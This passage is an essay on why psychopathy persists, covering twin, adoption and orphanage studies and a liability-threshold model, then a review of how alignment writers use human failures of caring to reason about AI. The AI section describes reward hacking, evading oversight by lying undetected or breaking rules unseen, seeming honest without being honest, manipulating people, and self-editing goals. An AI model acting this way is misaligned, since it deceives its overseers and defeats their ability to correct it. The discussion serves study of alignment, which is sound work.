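Natural selection has acted strongly on the vertebrate heart for roughly half a billion years. Until surgeons learned to repair serious heart defects, most babies who had one died. Yet two or three babies in 1,000 are still born with a serious defect, because of new mutations, missing or extra chromosomes, illness or drugs during pregnancy, or accidents as the embryo develops. Selection can make such defects rarer but cannot eliminate them.

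Schizophrenia shows that a disorder can stay common even when people who have it have far fewer children. Power, Kyaga and colleagues (2013) found that Swedish men with schizophrenia had about a quarter as many children as other men, and women with it had about half as many as other women. That is a reduction in fitness of around 65%. With a mutation rate of 0.00001, a recessive gene that reduced fitness this much would cause the disorder in only about 1.5 people per 100,000, so it would take more than 300 such genes to produce a rate of 0.5%. Geneticists have found 287 regions of the genome that affect the risk, nearly all of them slightly.

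Mayo and Leach (2006) accepted Keller and Miller's account of how common, harmful, heritable mental disorders persist, but questioned whether there was any paradox to explain. In *Are common, harmful, heritable mental disorders common*, they asked whether mental disorders are common compared with physical ones. Psychopathy does not seem to be. If all psychopaths are failures of caring, selection has made caring about as reliable as the heart or the ear. That would be quite impressive, because concern for people outside the family is probably a much younger function than either.

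The comparison has a weakness, because the frequency of psychopathy depends on where Hare drew his cutoff, whereas a doctor can see a hole in the heart on a scan. Wakefield similarly thought that high rates of mental disorder in general might be misleading, because surveys do not reliably separate disorders from normal variation. Heart defect rates also depend on a cutoff, and many more than 1% of hearts would count as defective if it included any slight irregularity. The psychopathy count includes only people whose lack of concern is severe, broad and lasting, so it is more like the count of serious heart defects than the count of all of them.

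The comparison also changes how to read the claim that selection failed to eliminate psychopathy despite having hundreds of thousands of years. At mutation-selection balance, new harmful mutations arise as fast as selection removes old ones, so another million years under the same conditions would leave the rate where it is. The rate would fall only if the mutation rate dropped, if psychopathy reduced people's reproductive success more than it does now, or if caring came to depend on fewer genes.

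## How much do genes, upbringing and chance each contribute?

Even if natural selection removed every gene variant that makes people callous, some children might still grow up with little concern for others. Identical twins start life with the same genes, but one can turn out much colder than the other. Researchers therefore use twins to estimate how much of the variation in callousness comes from genes, from the home and from everything else.

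### How twin studies divide up the differences

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, the extra resemblance probably comes from genes.

Suppose the correlation in callousness is 0.55 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins. The gap of 0.25 comes from the half of the genes that only identical twins share, so the full effect of genes is twice that. The heritability is therefore 50%, meaning genes account for half of the variation. Genes alone would give identical twins a correlation of 0.50, so the other 0.05 comes from the shared environment, which is anything besides genes that makes twins alike, such as a poor neighbourhood. The remaining 45% of the variation comes from whatever makes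 identical twins differ.

That last part includes experiences that only one twin has, such as a head injury, a cruel teacher or a father who picks on one child. It also includes chance in development, because genes do not fix the position of every cell and connection. Two brains that grow from the same genes come out slightly different, as identical twins' fingerprints do. Measurement error is included too, because a teacher who misjudges one twin makes the pair look less alike than they are. In *Maternal expressions of warmth and negativity and adolescent mental health*, the correlation between identical twins for symptoms of conduct disorder at age 12 was 0.69. The other 31% of the variation was individual environment and error together, which a twin study cannot separate.

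Heritability describes a population at a particular time, not an individual, so a heritability of 50% does not mean that half of one man's coldness comes from his genes. The figure would rise if every child had an equally good home, because fewer environmental differences would remain. Twin studies assume that families treat fraternal twins about as much alike as identical ones. If parents treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect callousness, the heritability estimate will be too high.

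### What the twin studies found

Most of the twin research is on children, although psychologists do not diagnose psychopathy before adulthood. Viding and McCrory (2017) write in *Understanding the development of psychopathy* that children "cannot present with psychopathy". But some children have callous-unemotional traits, meaning a lack of guilt, concern and emotional response to others. These children are more likely than others to become psychopaths.

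The best-known estimate comes from Viding, Blair and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds*. Teachers rated 3,687 pairs of British twins for callous-unemotional traits at the end of their first school year. The researchers selected same-sex pairs in which at least one twin scored 1.3 standard deviations or more above the average, which is roughly the top tenth of a bell curve, and checked how close the other twin was to the average. Genes accounted for 67% of the difference between the high scorers and everyone else, and the shared environment for 6%. At those percentages, if the high scorers were two standard deviations above average, their identical twins would be about 1.5 above and their fraternal twins about 0.8.

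The team also compared two groups of badly behaved children. Genes accounted for 81% of antisocial behaviour in children who were also callous, but only 30% in those who were not. This difference is the main reason people call psychopathy strongly genetic. But the confidence intervals are wide, 50% to 112% for the first group and −10% to 70% for the second, so the real difference could be much smaller.

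Later studies of people at other ages have produced a wide range of estimates. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* (Tuvblad, Fanti and colleagues, 2016) used preschool teachers' ratings of 1,189 Swedish children. The review *Callous–unemotional traits as a cross-disorders construct* includes a study in which 1,252 twins filled in a personality questionnaire at 17 and again at 24. *Elucidating the role of negative parenting in the genetic v. environmental influences* (Dotterer, Vazquez and colleagues, 2023) used a short questionnaire, based partly on Hare's checklist, filled in by 1,842 Finnish adults with an average age of about 37.

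| Age | Who did the rating | Genes | Shared environment | Individual part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Preschool teachers | 25% | 48% | 27% |
| 7, high scorers only | Teachers | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| 17 | The twins themselves | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| 24 | The twins themselves | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| About 37 | The twins themselves | 28% to 36% | 0% to 7% | 57% to 68% |

The Finnish paper gives 42% as the lower end of the range for the individual part. That cannot be right, because the three parts must add up to 100%. If genes account for at most 36% and the shared environment for at most 7%, the individual part must be at least 57%.

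The Swedish result differs from the others. At age 5, the correlation for callous-unemotional traits was 0.72 between identical boys and 0.66 between fraternal boys, which suggests that genes had little influence. Home may affect these traits more in young children than in older ones. Or some teachers may have rated both twins and judged them as a pair, which would make both identical and fraternal twins look more alike.

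Heritability seems to fall with age, but the method of rating changes too. A parent or teacher who rates both twins tends to make them look similar, while adults who rate themselves each make their own mistakes. Mothers' ratings give the highest heritability estimates. The Finnish questionnaire had only 19 items, and answers on some of its scales were not very consistent, which increases the share attributed to individual influences. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, followed 8,958 twin pairs from age 7 to 16 and found that genes accounted for 76.5% of the differences in children's starting level, but only 43.6% of the differences in how the traits changed afterwards.

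Reviews that combine studies generally support a moderate heritability. *The heritability of antisocial behavior*, a meta-analysis of 12 twin and 3 adoption studies, estimated it at about 0.5, though for crime and aggression rather than callousness. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Psychopathy* pooled 16 separate twin samples and found that models with no effect of shared environment generally fitted best. A heritability of 0.5 is therefore a fair middle estimate, and 0.3 to 0.7 covers most of the results. Adult twin studies generally use questionnaires, because rating every twin on Hare's checklist would require long interviews and access to their files. The heritability of a score of 30 on that checklist could therefore be different.

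### Parents and adoptive parents

Parents may still matter even though the shared environment contributes little, because they often treat two children differently. To test whether this matters, Waller, Hyde and colleagues (2018) compared identical twins within pairs in *Parenting is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression*. According to *Annual Research Review*, the twin who received harsher parenting tended to be more aggressive and callous, and the twin who received less warmth tended to be more callous.

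Genes cannot explain a difference between identical twins, but harsh treatment may be a result of callousness rather than its cause, since a cold child may provoke it. Another twin study, cited by Dotterer and colleagues, checked for this and found that differences in discipline at age 7 did not predict differences in callousness at 12 once the researchers allowed for how callous the twins already were. In Dotterer and colleagues' own Finnish sample, adults who remembered harsh parents reported more manipulation, recklessness and antisocial behaviour, but hardly any more callousness.

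Adoption gives a cleaner test because the parents who pass on the genes do not bring up the child. An American study by Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 children adopted a few days after birth. The researchers asked the biological mothers about serious antisocial acts they had committed. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers filmed some of the adoptive mothers tidying up with their child for three minutes and counted how often each mother said things like "good job". At 27 months, the adoptive mothers reported on the children's callous behaviour.

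Adopted children were slightly more callous if their biological mothers were more antisocial. For each standard deviation increase in the mother's antisocial behaviour, the child's callousness was 0.16 standard deviations higher. The increase was 0.24 where the adoptive mother gave little praise and 0.01 where she gave a lot, so warm parenting seemed to cancel the inherited risk. A companion paper, *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016), reported a similar pattern for fearlessness inherited from the biological mother.

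These effects are small, and they concern toddlers, few of whom had serious problems. The researchers filmed only the 334 families in the first cohort, and three minutes is a short sample of how a mother behaves. Most of the adoptive families were also well off. The study is good evidence that genes and upbringing together influence callousness at age two, but we can't estimate from it how many psychopaths better parenting would prevent.

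### Children in Romanian institutions

The strongest evidence on upbringing comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which enrolled 136 children living in Romanian institutions, at an average age of 22 months. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to foster parents with special training and support, and the other half to the usual care. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups should come from the care.

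*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) measured callous-unemotional traits in 95 of the 136 children when they were nearly 13, along with 50 children who had never lived in an institution. The children from institutions had more of these traits on average. Boys assigned to foster care had fewer than boys assigned to the usual care. The benefit seemed to come from foster parents who responded when the boy was distressed, and general warmth did not explain it.

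The finding is less solid than it sounds. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) points out that average scores did not differ significantly between the two randomised groups when boys and girls were taken together. The difference appeared when the researchers counted only children scoring more than two standard deviations above the mean, which children in the usual care were 7.2 times as likely to do. On a bell curve, only about 2% of children score that high, or three or four out of 145. Even if the real number was a few times larger, moving one or two children across the cut-off would change the ratio a lot.

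Other studies of Romanian orphans have also given mixed results. Pasalich and colleagues found that among children whom British families adopted from Romanian institutions, time spent in an institution did not predict callousness at 15. They also describe a theory that there are two routes to callousness. In the first, children have weak emotional responses from the start, mainly for genetic reasons. In the second, children feel strongly but learn to shut their feelings off after abuse or neglect, and they tend to be more anxious. The second route resembles the idea that callousness is a response to a harsh childhood. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026) note in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* that little research had directly tested whether the first route is more genetic.

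### Injuries to the front of the brain

Sometimes a single event seems to disrupt the development of caring. The best-known cases are two people, aged 20 and 23 when Anderson and colleagues examined them, who had suffered damage early in life to the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes them as lacking empathy and behaving amorally. According to *The role of medial prefrontal cortex in early social cognition*, patients with such early damage had normal basic mental abilities, but they stole and were violent. They also reasoned about moral problems mostly from their own point of view, and at a much lower level than other people their age.

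Patients who suffer similar damage as adults also ignore the consequences of their actions, but they usually keep their moral knowledge. This suggests that the region helps children learn about other people, and that adults can manage with what they have already learned. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* traces reports of early damage back to 1948 and adds that problems may not appear until children are older and more is expected of them.

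Such cases are rare, and doctors are more likely to publish the ones with striking outcomes. Nobody knows how many children with similar injuries grow up kind. Patients like the one described in 1948 are also often impulsive and tactless rather than cold. And since scans of psychopaths have mostly found nothing unusual in the prefrontal region, such injuries probably explain few cases of psychopathy. But they make it plausible that a child with ordinary genes and a good home can lose much of the capacity for concern through an accident. A malformation from birth may have a similar effect. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a 14-year-old boy whose psychiatric problems stem from one, though such a malformation could itself have a genetic cause.

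### From heritability to the chance of being a psychopath

Heritability is about how scores vary, while the argument from psychopathy is about how many people fall beyond a cut-off. Geneticists connect the two with the liability-threshold model, in which everyone has a liability, the sum of many small influences that make a condition more or less likely. The model treats these influences as independent, so liability follows a bell curve, and people whose liability is above a threshold have the condition. The model suits psychopathy fairly well, since psychopathy is a matter of degree and the cut-off is a convention.

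We can model liability to psychopathy as a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, assuming a prevalence of 1%, a heritability of 0.5 and no effect of shared environment. The top 1% of the curve begins at 2.33, so that is the threshold for psychopathy. Genes account for half of the variance and non-genetic influences specific to the individual account for the other half, so each has a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.71.

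The identical twin of a psychopath shares only the genetic half of the psychopath's liability. People above the threshold of 2.33 have an average liability of 2.67, so the twin's expected liability is half of that, 1.33. The twin's actual liability varies around this with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. To reach the threshold, the twin has to be (2.33 − 1.33) / 0.87 = 1.15 standard deviations above expectation, which happens about 12.6% of the time. Using the full range of psychopaths' liabilities instead of their average raises this slightly, to 13%.

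The identical twin of someone who is not a psychopath has a 0.88% chance of being one. Among 10,000 pairs, 100 first twins are psychopaths, and 13 of them have a twin who is one too. There are also 100 psychopaths among the second twins, so the other 87 have a twin who is not a psychopath. The first twin is not a psychopath in 9,900 pairs, and 87 out of 9,900 is 0.88%.

Genes contribute 0 to the liability of a person whose genetic risk is exactly average, so the individual part must reach 2.33 by itself. That is 2.33 / 0.71 = 3.29 standard deviations, which happens in about 0.05% of such people, or 1 in 2,000.

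| Chance of being a psychopath | Heritability 0.3 | Heritability 0.5 | Heritability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twin of a psychopath | 5.6% | 13% | 27% |
| Identical twin of someone who is not one | 0.95% | 0.88% | 0.74% |
| Person with exactly average genetic risk | 0.27% | 0.05% | 0.001% |

The middle row barely changes, because 99% of people are not psychopaths, so we learn little about someone's genes from knowing that he isn't one. The bottom row changes about 250-fold, because a higher heritability means that less of the variation comes from luck.

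### One set of genes, many outcomes

The same genes can produce a psychopath and someone who is not one. If heritability is 0.5, 87% of psychopaths' identical twins are below the cut-off for psychopathy. Some failures of caring therefore come from the genes a person happens to get, and others from how that person develops and what happens in their life.

Most psychopaths in the model had bad luck with both their genes and the individual part of their risk. On average, they are nearly 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on each. A typical psychopath would have ended up below the threshold if either had been average, so the 1% can't be neatly divided into genetic and environmental cases.

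If someone made 10,000 clones of a person with average genetic risk and placed them in ordinary homes, about five would be psychopaths. Using one good set of genes removes the genetic variation between people but leaves the variation in how each person develops. If the person cloned were instead two standard deviations above average in genetic risk, every clone would start with that same high risk, and about 1,000 of the 10,000 would be psychopaths.

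Choosing whom to clone is also hard because nobody can see a person's genetic risk directly. Cloning someone merely because he is not a psychopath would reduce the rate only from 1% to about 0.9%. Cloning someone noticeably kinder than average, with a liability one standard deviation below the mean, would reduce it to about 0.055%, almost as low as with exactly average genes.

### How far to trust the calculation

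The weakest part of the calculation is its reliance on the far end of a bell curve. Twin studies measure how ordinary children and adults vary, and even the high scorers in the 2005 study were roughly the top tenth. The estimate for people with average genes depends on the range more than three standard deviations from the mean, where there are hardly any data. If one child in 1,000 suffered a brain injury or deprivation so severe that it caused psychopathy whatever their genes, everyone's risk would rise by 0.1 percentage points. That would hardly change the 1%, but it would triple the 0.05% estimated for people with average genes.

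Measurement error has the opposite effect. If a fifth of the variation in measured scores were error, the heritability of the real trait would be 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, and the risk with average genes would fall from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 14,000. A lower assumed prevalence also reduces this risk. If heritability stays at 0.5 but prevalence is 0.27%, the average of the strict community surveys, instead of 1%, the risk falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 24,000. That is about a twelvefold drop in risk for a less than fourfold drop in prevalence.

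The model also assumes that genes and environment don't change each other's effects. The adoption study suggests that this is wrong, at least for toddlers, since inherited risk mattered much more in homes with little praise. If so, there is no single risk for a given set of genes, and clones raised in bad homes would be at higher risk than the model predicts. The assumption that shared environment has no effect is doubtful too. *Using twin-pairs to assess potential bias in polygenic prediction of externalising behaviours* attributes between 7% and 37% of the variation in parents' ratings of callous-unemotional traits to shared environment. If the shared part were 20% and heritability stayed at 0.5, the chance that a psychopath's identical twin is also a psychopath would rise from 13% to 27%, because the twins would share a home as well as genes. The risk for a person with average genes would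 still be 0.05%, provided that homes varied as much as they do now.

Researchers could in principle check the 13% by finding psychopaths who have an identical twin and rating the twin. But fewer than one person in a hundred is an identical twin, so finding 100 such psychopaths would mean searching through more than 10,000. Hare's largest dataset of North American prisoners included 5,408 men, most of whom were not psychopaths.

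## What have writers on AI concluded from human failures of caring?

Writers on AI who bring up psychopaths mostly argue about whether human kindness is a good sign for AI. They rarely ask how common psychopaths are or how their coldness develops. Hopeful writers point out that most people care about others, so some process must produce caring minds. Others reply that AI developers are not using that process, or that it works only in conditions a powerful machine would not share. A few writers use a figure for the share of uncaring people, but to answer questions about people or what people write.

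### The process that makes people care

In 2022 the researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that people working on AI alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, were neglecting their best evidence, which is human beings. People are generally intelligent, and many care about others, including some much weaker than themselves. Something in each person's development produces this, so a way to produce it exists, whether or not anyone understands it yet. A useful account would name the innate rewards and early experiences involved and explain how learning turns them into concern for others. Saying only that natural selection made us kind leaves out how this happens in a child's brain.

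*Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, argues that expectations about the safety of AGI should draw much more on what we know about animals and especially humans, the only general intelligence that exists.

On this approach, psychopaths are a useful comparison case. Some people care about animal suffering and others don't, and most people care about strangers in distress while psychopaths hardly do. Finding out what causes these differences would teach researchers something about how caring develops. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether psychopaths are 0.1% or 4% of the population, as long as there are enough of them to study.

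In the debate that followed, a defender of the essay compared human kindness to the flight of birds. No bird can lift a ton, but aircraft that use the same aerodynamics can carry far more. Likewise, a machine built on the same principles as human kindness need not share its limits. The defender was also encouraged by how much people differ in kindness. Halving a group of 1,000 people ten times leaves about one person, so ten yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out the kindest. If so little selection finds someone much kinder than average, engineers who understood the process should be able to increase kindness much further.

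The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the variety of human values as a bad sign. Neither that inference nor the more hopeful one from unusually kind people is very secure. The tallest man in 1,000 is much taller than average, but that is no reason to think a man could be five metres tall. If genes account for half of the differences in caring, about half of the kindest person's lead over the average comes from upbringing, chance or measurement error, and a copy of her innate drives would not include that half.

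Other critics of the essay worried about what happens when a mind gains more control over its surroundings. Sex and having children went together until contraception let many people have sex while avoiding children. An AI that valued human happiness might similarly find a way to get the feeling of having helped without actually helping. Defenders replied that people don't simply chase whatever their brains reward, since most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure if it killed someone they loved.

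### Why Byrnes is not reassured

The imaginary optimist in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* is reassured that almost none of the minds we know of are ruthless. Byrnes objects to the choice of minds and also asks how a very capable AI would work. An AI that could run companies for years or invent new sciences would need some way to find actions that succeed, since random ones almost never would. He thinks only two ways work in practice.

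Some AI systems, such as reinforcement learning agents and planning programs, search for actions that bring about a preferred future. The search will use any means that works unless something rules it out. If the goal is to make a person happy, one effective method is to drug him by force. An AI penalized for lying may learn only that it's bad to get caught. DeepMind published a collection of small, real cases in 2020. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for raising the bottom face of the red block. The arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it.

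The other way is imitation, in which a language model learns to predict what people would write. In Byrnes's view, a language model gets nearly all its abilities this way, and because most of the people it imitates are not ruthless, it is not ruthless by default either. So he agrees with the optimist about the chatbots of early 2026. But he doesn't think imitation can take an AI far beyond what people already know, so he expects developers who want superintelligence to turn to the first method.

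One reader objected that a language model might keep human-like goals while further training by trial and error made it more capable. Byrnes asked the reader to imagine millions of language models in a sealed box for thousands of years, inventing new sciences as our ancestors did. He thinks they could decide which new ideas to keep only by testing what works, and that the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries. This is a forecast about a technology that is changing quickly, and many people in the field disagree with it. His argument about minds without social drives doesn't depend on this forecast.

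The human brain also learns by reinforcement and makes plans, so Byrnes has to explain why most people aren't ruthless. He credits the social drives, above all Approval Reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he explains why an ordinary reward would not have the same effect. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. The robot would come to want her to notice it following the rules, and would be willing to break them behind her back. On his theory, Approval Reward also responds to a person's own thoughts. Someone who plans to cheat a friend imagines what the friend would think of him and feels bad at once, even if the friend will never find out.

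Byrnes expects reinforcement learning agents to have nothing like Approval Reward unless programmers put it there, and he says nobody yet knows how. He uses sociopaths as an illustration of people who arguably lack it, and he thinks some of them plan a little more like the AIs he expects. He doesn't estimate how many sociopaths there are, and a figure wouldn't help his argument. Roughly one child in 1,000 is born deaf, but we can't infer from this whether a robot without a microphone can hear. Psychopathy may likewise show what happens when a component is missing or weak, but its rarity among people is not evidence about machines that were never given the component.

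I think this answers the optimist, whose "nearly 100%" counts only humans and systems that imitate humans.

 

It is less clear that psychopaths support his picture of a mind without social drives, since their sympathy seems to be weak or dormant rather than absent. The claim that reinforcement learning agents are ruthless by default also comes mostly from games and simulations, where only the score counted. Applying it to a general intelligence is a long extrapolation. Still, it would be odd if a system whose reward never depended on other people came to care about them.

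### What a copy would not share with people

If engineers did install social drives in an AI, Byrnes sees two ways to argue that the result would be safe. The easy argument would work if the AI were within the human range in every respect, because whatever we observe in people would then apply to it, presumably including how often they turn out callous. But the AI would not grow up in a human body or community, and it could have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain can hold. Engineers would therefore need the hard argument, which requires knowing how innate drives and experience combine to produce a person's morals. Byrnes says no one has yet written the textbook on that subject.

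Byrnes doesn't expect extra intelligence to make up for a lack of caring. The mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and, as far as he can tell, a good person. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, was also brilliant, but Byrnes despises him. Even if smarter people were kinder on average, he would hesitate to assume the trend continues far beyond the human range.

The copy would probably be incomplete as well. Byrnes suggests that a realistic hope might be to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour. Those proportions come from a familiar rule of thumb, not an estimate, and the missing behaviour could be the part that matters most. He also believes that engineers could turn spite down and compassion up, because the circuits for them are separate, but he expects side effects, and other good and bad drives may be impossible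 to separate.

Too much compassion can also make an AI dangerous. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that Sympathy Reward by itself would produce an AI that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible, whatever they think about it. Such an AI might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. In people, Approval Reward restrains this tendency because we take pride in respecting what others want. He reasons that some strength of Sympathy Reward must be enough to matter without overwhelming everything else, but nobody knows what that strength is. Psychopathy surveys contain no cases of this failure because they are designed to identify people who care too little.

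An AI could also care about the wrong things. Byrnes thinks people recognise one another through innate responses to faces, voices, ways of walking and touch, and that learning widens or narrows the circle of those they care about. Most of us feel nothing for bacteria, and people disagree about flies. An AI with a slightly different sense of who counts might ignore human beings, or devote a great deal of effort to the welfare of teddy bears. Battalion 101, on Goldhagen's account, is a human example of too narrow a circle.

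Even if all this went well, competition might undo it. Byrnes expects pressure to replace generous AIs with selfish ones that compete harder, much as a company might replace a scrupulous salesman with a less scrupulous one who sells more.

### Kindness without equals

Seth Herd, who also works on alignment, thinks people are decent largely because of the society around them, and that an AGI would not live in such a society. Psychopaths are only a small part of his evidence. He believes some of the people who start genocides are psychopaths, but that many who join in persuade themselves that the victims started the conflict or are not really human, which lets them keep a good opinion of themselves and avoid trouble with their peers. He thinks others know better but go along because they fear for their families. His account fits Browning's policemen well. Someone replied to Herd that a language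 model has no peer group to pressure it. That may be true of a single chatbot, but many copies working together could become one another's peers.

Roger Dearnaley, another writer on alignment, worries more about power. He thinks the average law-abiding person becomes a little less law-abiding when certain that nobody will find out, and looks after family and friends first. He judges what a normal human mind would do with vastly more power than anyone else by how we treat farm animals and other primates, and by what autocrats have done.

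Autocrats are a poor sample for much the same reason as prisoners. People who gain absolute power have usually wanted it badly and removed their rivals, so they were probably more ruthless than average before they had it. Other people treat the powerless well. Parents have enormous power over small children and mostly love them, though this may depend on a drive aimed at their own children. Some people give up meat for the sake of animals they will never meet, though they are a minority.

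Some decency may also be a kind of insurance. A critic of Turner and Pope's essay suggested that healthy people support rules that protect the sick partly because they could fall ill themselves. A machine that never expected to be weak would not have that reason to support such rules.

Byrnes was undecided on the problem for a long time, and he presents his thinking as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist begins with a popular theory that much of what people do is meant to win admiration. A superintelligence with the same wish could brainwash everyone into adoring it. Honesty has a similar weakness. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed, but a far more capable AI could make plans that no one could discover. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward produces cooperation only between people of similar power, who can catch and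 shame each other.

The optimist replies that people also want to be a certain kind of person. Some care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whose approval they couldn't win by brainwashing. Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and his honesty doesn't look much like fear of disapproval. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the listener wouldn't mind, yet he will happily annoy people by contradicting them in public if he is sure he's right. The optimist agrees that fear of discovery alone would be useless in an AI, because a ruthless AI would wait until it had a very good plan.

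The pessimist suspects that this pride fades without occasional real approval or disapproval. People who live without company, or with unchecked power over others, often go badly wrong. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. If human pride does need outside approval or disapproval to last, engineers might find out why and remove the need from their machines. The pessimist doubts that they could.

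Byrnes concludes that some motives survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. He compares two routes to becoming a proud wine expert. One man takes up wine because friends he admires like it. Another loves the taste, comes to admire people who share his enthusiasm, and then takes pride in being like them. Byrnes distrusts the first route for an AI. A machine that wants a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because the person reacts to how honest it seems. He would rather give it a strong dislike of confusion and hope that this grows into pride in finding and telling the truth.

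He admits the plan sounds convoluted, and he is still unsure of parts of the mechanism. The evidence on both sides is mostly introspection and the examples of a few famous rulers. Research on psychopathy can't settle the matter, because hardly any of the people psychologists have rated ever had unlimited power.

### Raising a machine like a child

If human kindness depends partly on upbringing, an AI may also need good parenting. In 1950, Alan Turing compared training a machine to raising a child. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that people should treat a developing AGI as parents treat a child whose independence they support. It argues that control probably won't work, given the signs of deception and rebellion in language models, and that lax parenting is also a mistake, because a child machine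 with access to critical systems could do great damage. It proposes that developers discuss updates with a system instead of announcing that they will shut it down.

The best-known objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field. He argues that children respond to loving parents because natural selection built them to. A machine designed only to make as many paperclips as possible would still pursue that goal however lovingly it was raised. Engineers would have to design a machine to become kind in response to kindness, and he thinks it would be easier to design one that was kind regardless of how people treated it. Byrnes adds that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees as family members, sometimes with terrible injuries as a result.

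The adoption research is consistent with Yudkowsky's point, because the toddlers who seemed to benefit from warm parenting all had human brains. The objection applies less to language models, which have learned from vast amounts of human writing. Byrnes grants that they behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, but he takes no position on whether that will last as they become more powerful. Discussion might therefore influence language models in ways it could never influence a paperclip maker.

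In 2017, David Jilk, Herd and colleagues proposed giving an AGI that imitates the essential computations of the human brain basic drives towards social interaction, then raising it in a loving human family. They argued that reasoning from human psychology is appropriate for such a machine, though not for other kinds, and that the drives might also help it become intelligent. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to this plan, because the machine would have social drives for its upbringing to develop. Herd has since decided that the plan is inadequate. He doubts both that engineers will manage to copy the drives and that the drives would be enough outside human society.

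Byrnes thinks such a family would probably work, but is not sure it's necessary or practical. He estimates that computers might run a brain-like AGI 1,000 times faster than a human brain, so it could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. Thousands of hours of conversation with parents would then take up most of the training time, and developers who skipped them would get ahead. He suggests that the machine could instead learn mostly by watching videos of people, which developers can speed up. Unlike parents of teenagers, they could also choose whom it admires.

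Byrnes also expects the effects of a good childhood to wear off. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after release and settle into whatever suited its innate drives and new surroundings, as a grown child does after moving to a distant city. This resembles the finding from twin research that a shared childhood home explains little of the variation in adult callousness. But that research compares ordinary homes, and Byrnes accepts that extreme deprivation, as in the Romanian orphanages, does lasting harm. An AI might also do something irreversible, or edit its own goals, before the effects of its childhood had faded.

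### The writers who use a number

Dearnaley comes closest to applying the rate of human failures to machines. He estimates that 2% to 4% of people have narcissistic, antisocial or psychopathic personalities, and infers that they wrote a few percent of the internet, mostly while hiding these traits. He worries that a sufficiently capable language model trained on their writing will understand them better than most people do.

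His range is plausible for the three conditions together, though it is far above the strict counts of psychopathy alone. Applying it to text assumes that people with these conditions write about as much as everyone else, which nobody has checked. Even if they do, a model would not necessarily act like a psychopath 2% to 4% of the time. A model that can imitate a liar can also recognise one, and its behaviour depends on its later training and on what people ask of it.

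David Althaus and his co-authors make the most use of the survey figures, in *What is malevolence?*, which is about the people who will control advanced AI. They define malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or fail to value it, and they fear that a malevolent person in charge of such a system could do lasting harm to the whole world. They rely on the Madrid review's pooled rate of 4.5% and its 12.9% rate for staff of companies and other organisations. They set aside the 1.2% from Hare's checklists because they think the checklists give too much weight to crime and the people they fear most will never have a conviction.

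The table applies four of the published rates to a hypothetical group of ten people who jointly control a powerful AI. It assumes that each member is as likely to be a psychopath as the people surveyed, and that the members' personalities are independent of one another.

| Rate of psychopathy | Where it comes from | Chance that at least one of ten is a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | Community surveys, strict cut-off | 3% |
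| 1.2% | Studies with Hare's checklists | 11% |
| 4.5% | All studies in the Madrid review | 37% |
| 12.9% | Staff of organisations | 75% |

Althaus and his co-authors apply a rate measured in people to other people, so they avoid the hardest step in the argument from psychopathy. Their choice of figures is more doubtful, because both the 4.5% and the 12.9% depend heavily on whom the researchers tested and how. They reasonably distrust a measure that depends on crime, but that doesn't make the other measures accurate.

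Their figures for narcissism depend heavily on the definition. A survey of 43,093 American adults found narcissistic personality disorder in 6.2% when only one of a person's symptoms had to cause problems in work or social life. The figure was 1.0% when every symptom that counted towards the diagnosis had to cause distress or difficulty.

They also cite a questionnaire answered by more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and about 12% denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. Some of these people may have been joking or thinking of one particular enemy, but the answers suggest that a wish to see someone suffer is far more common than psychopathy.

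Althaus and his co-authors expect people in power to be more malevolent on average than the public, because ruthless people may want power more and be better at keeping it. But they note that the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy tends to hurt people's careers. Testing leaders directly might not help much, since an intelligent person who wants to pass could get past any existing test for these traits.

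## How often would engineered copies of social instincts fail?

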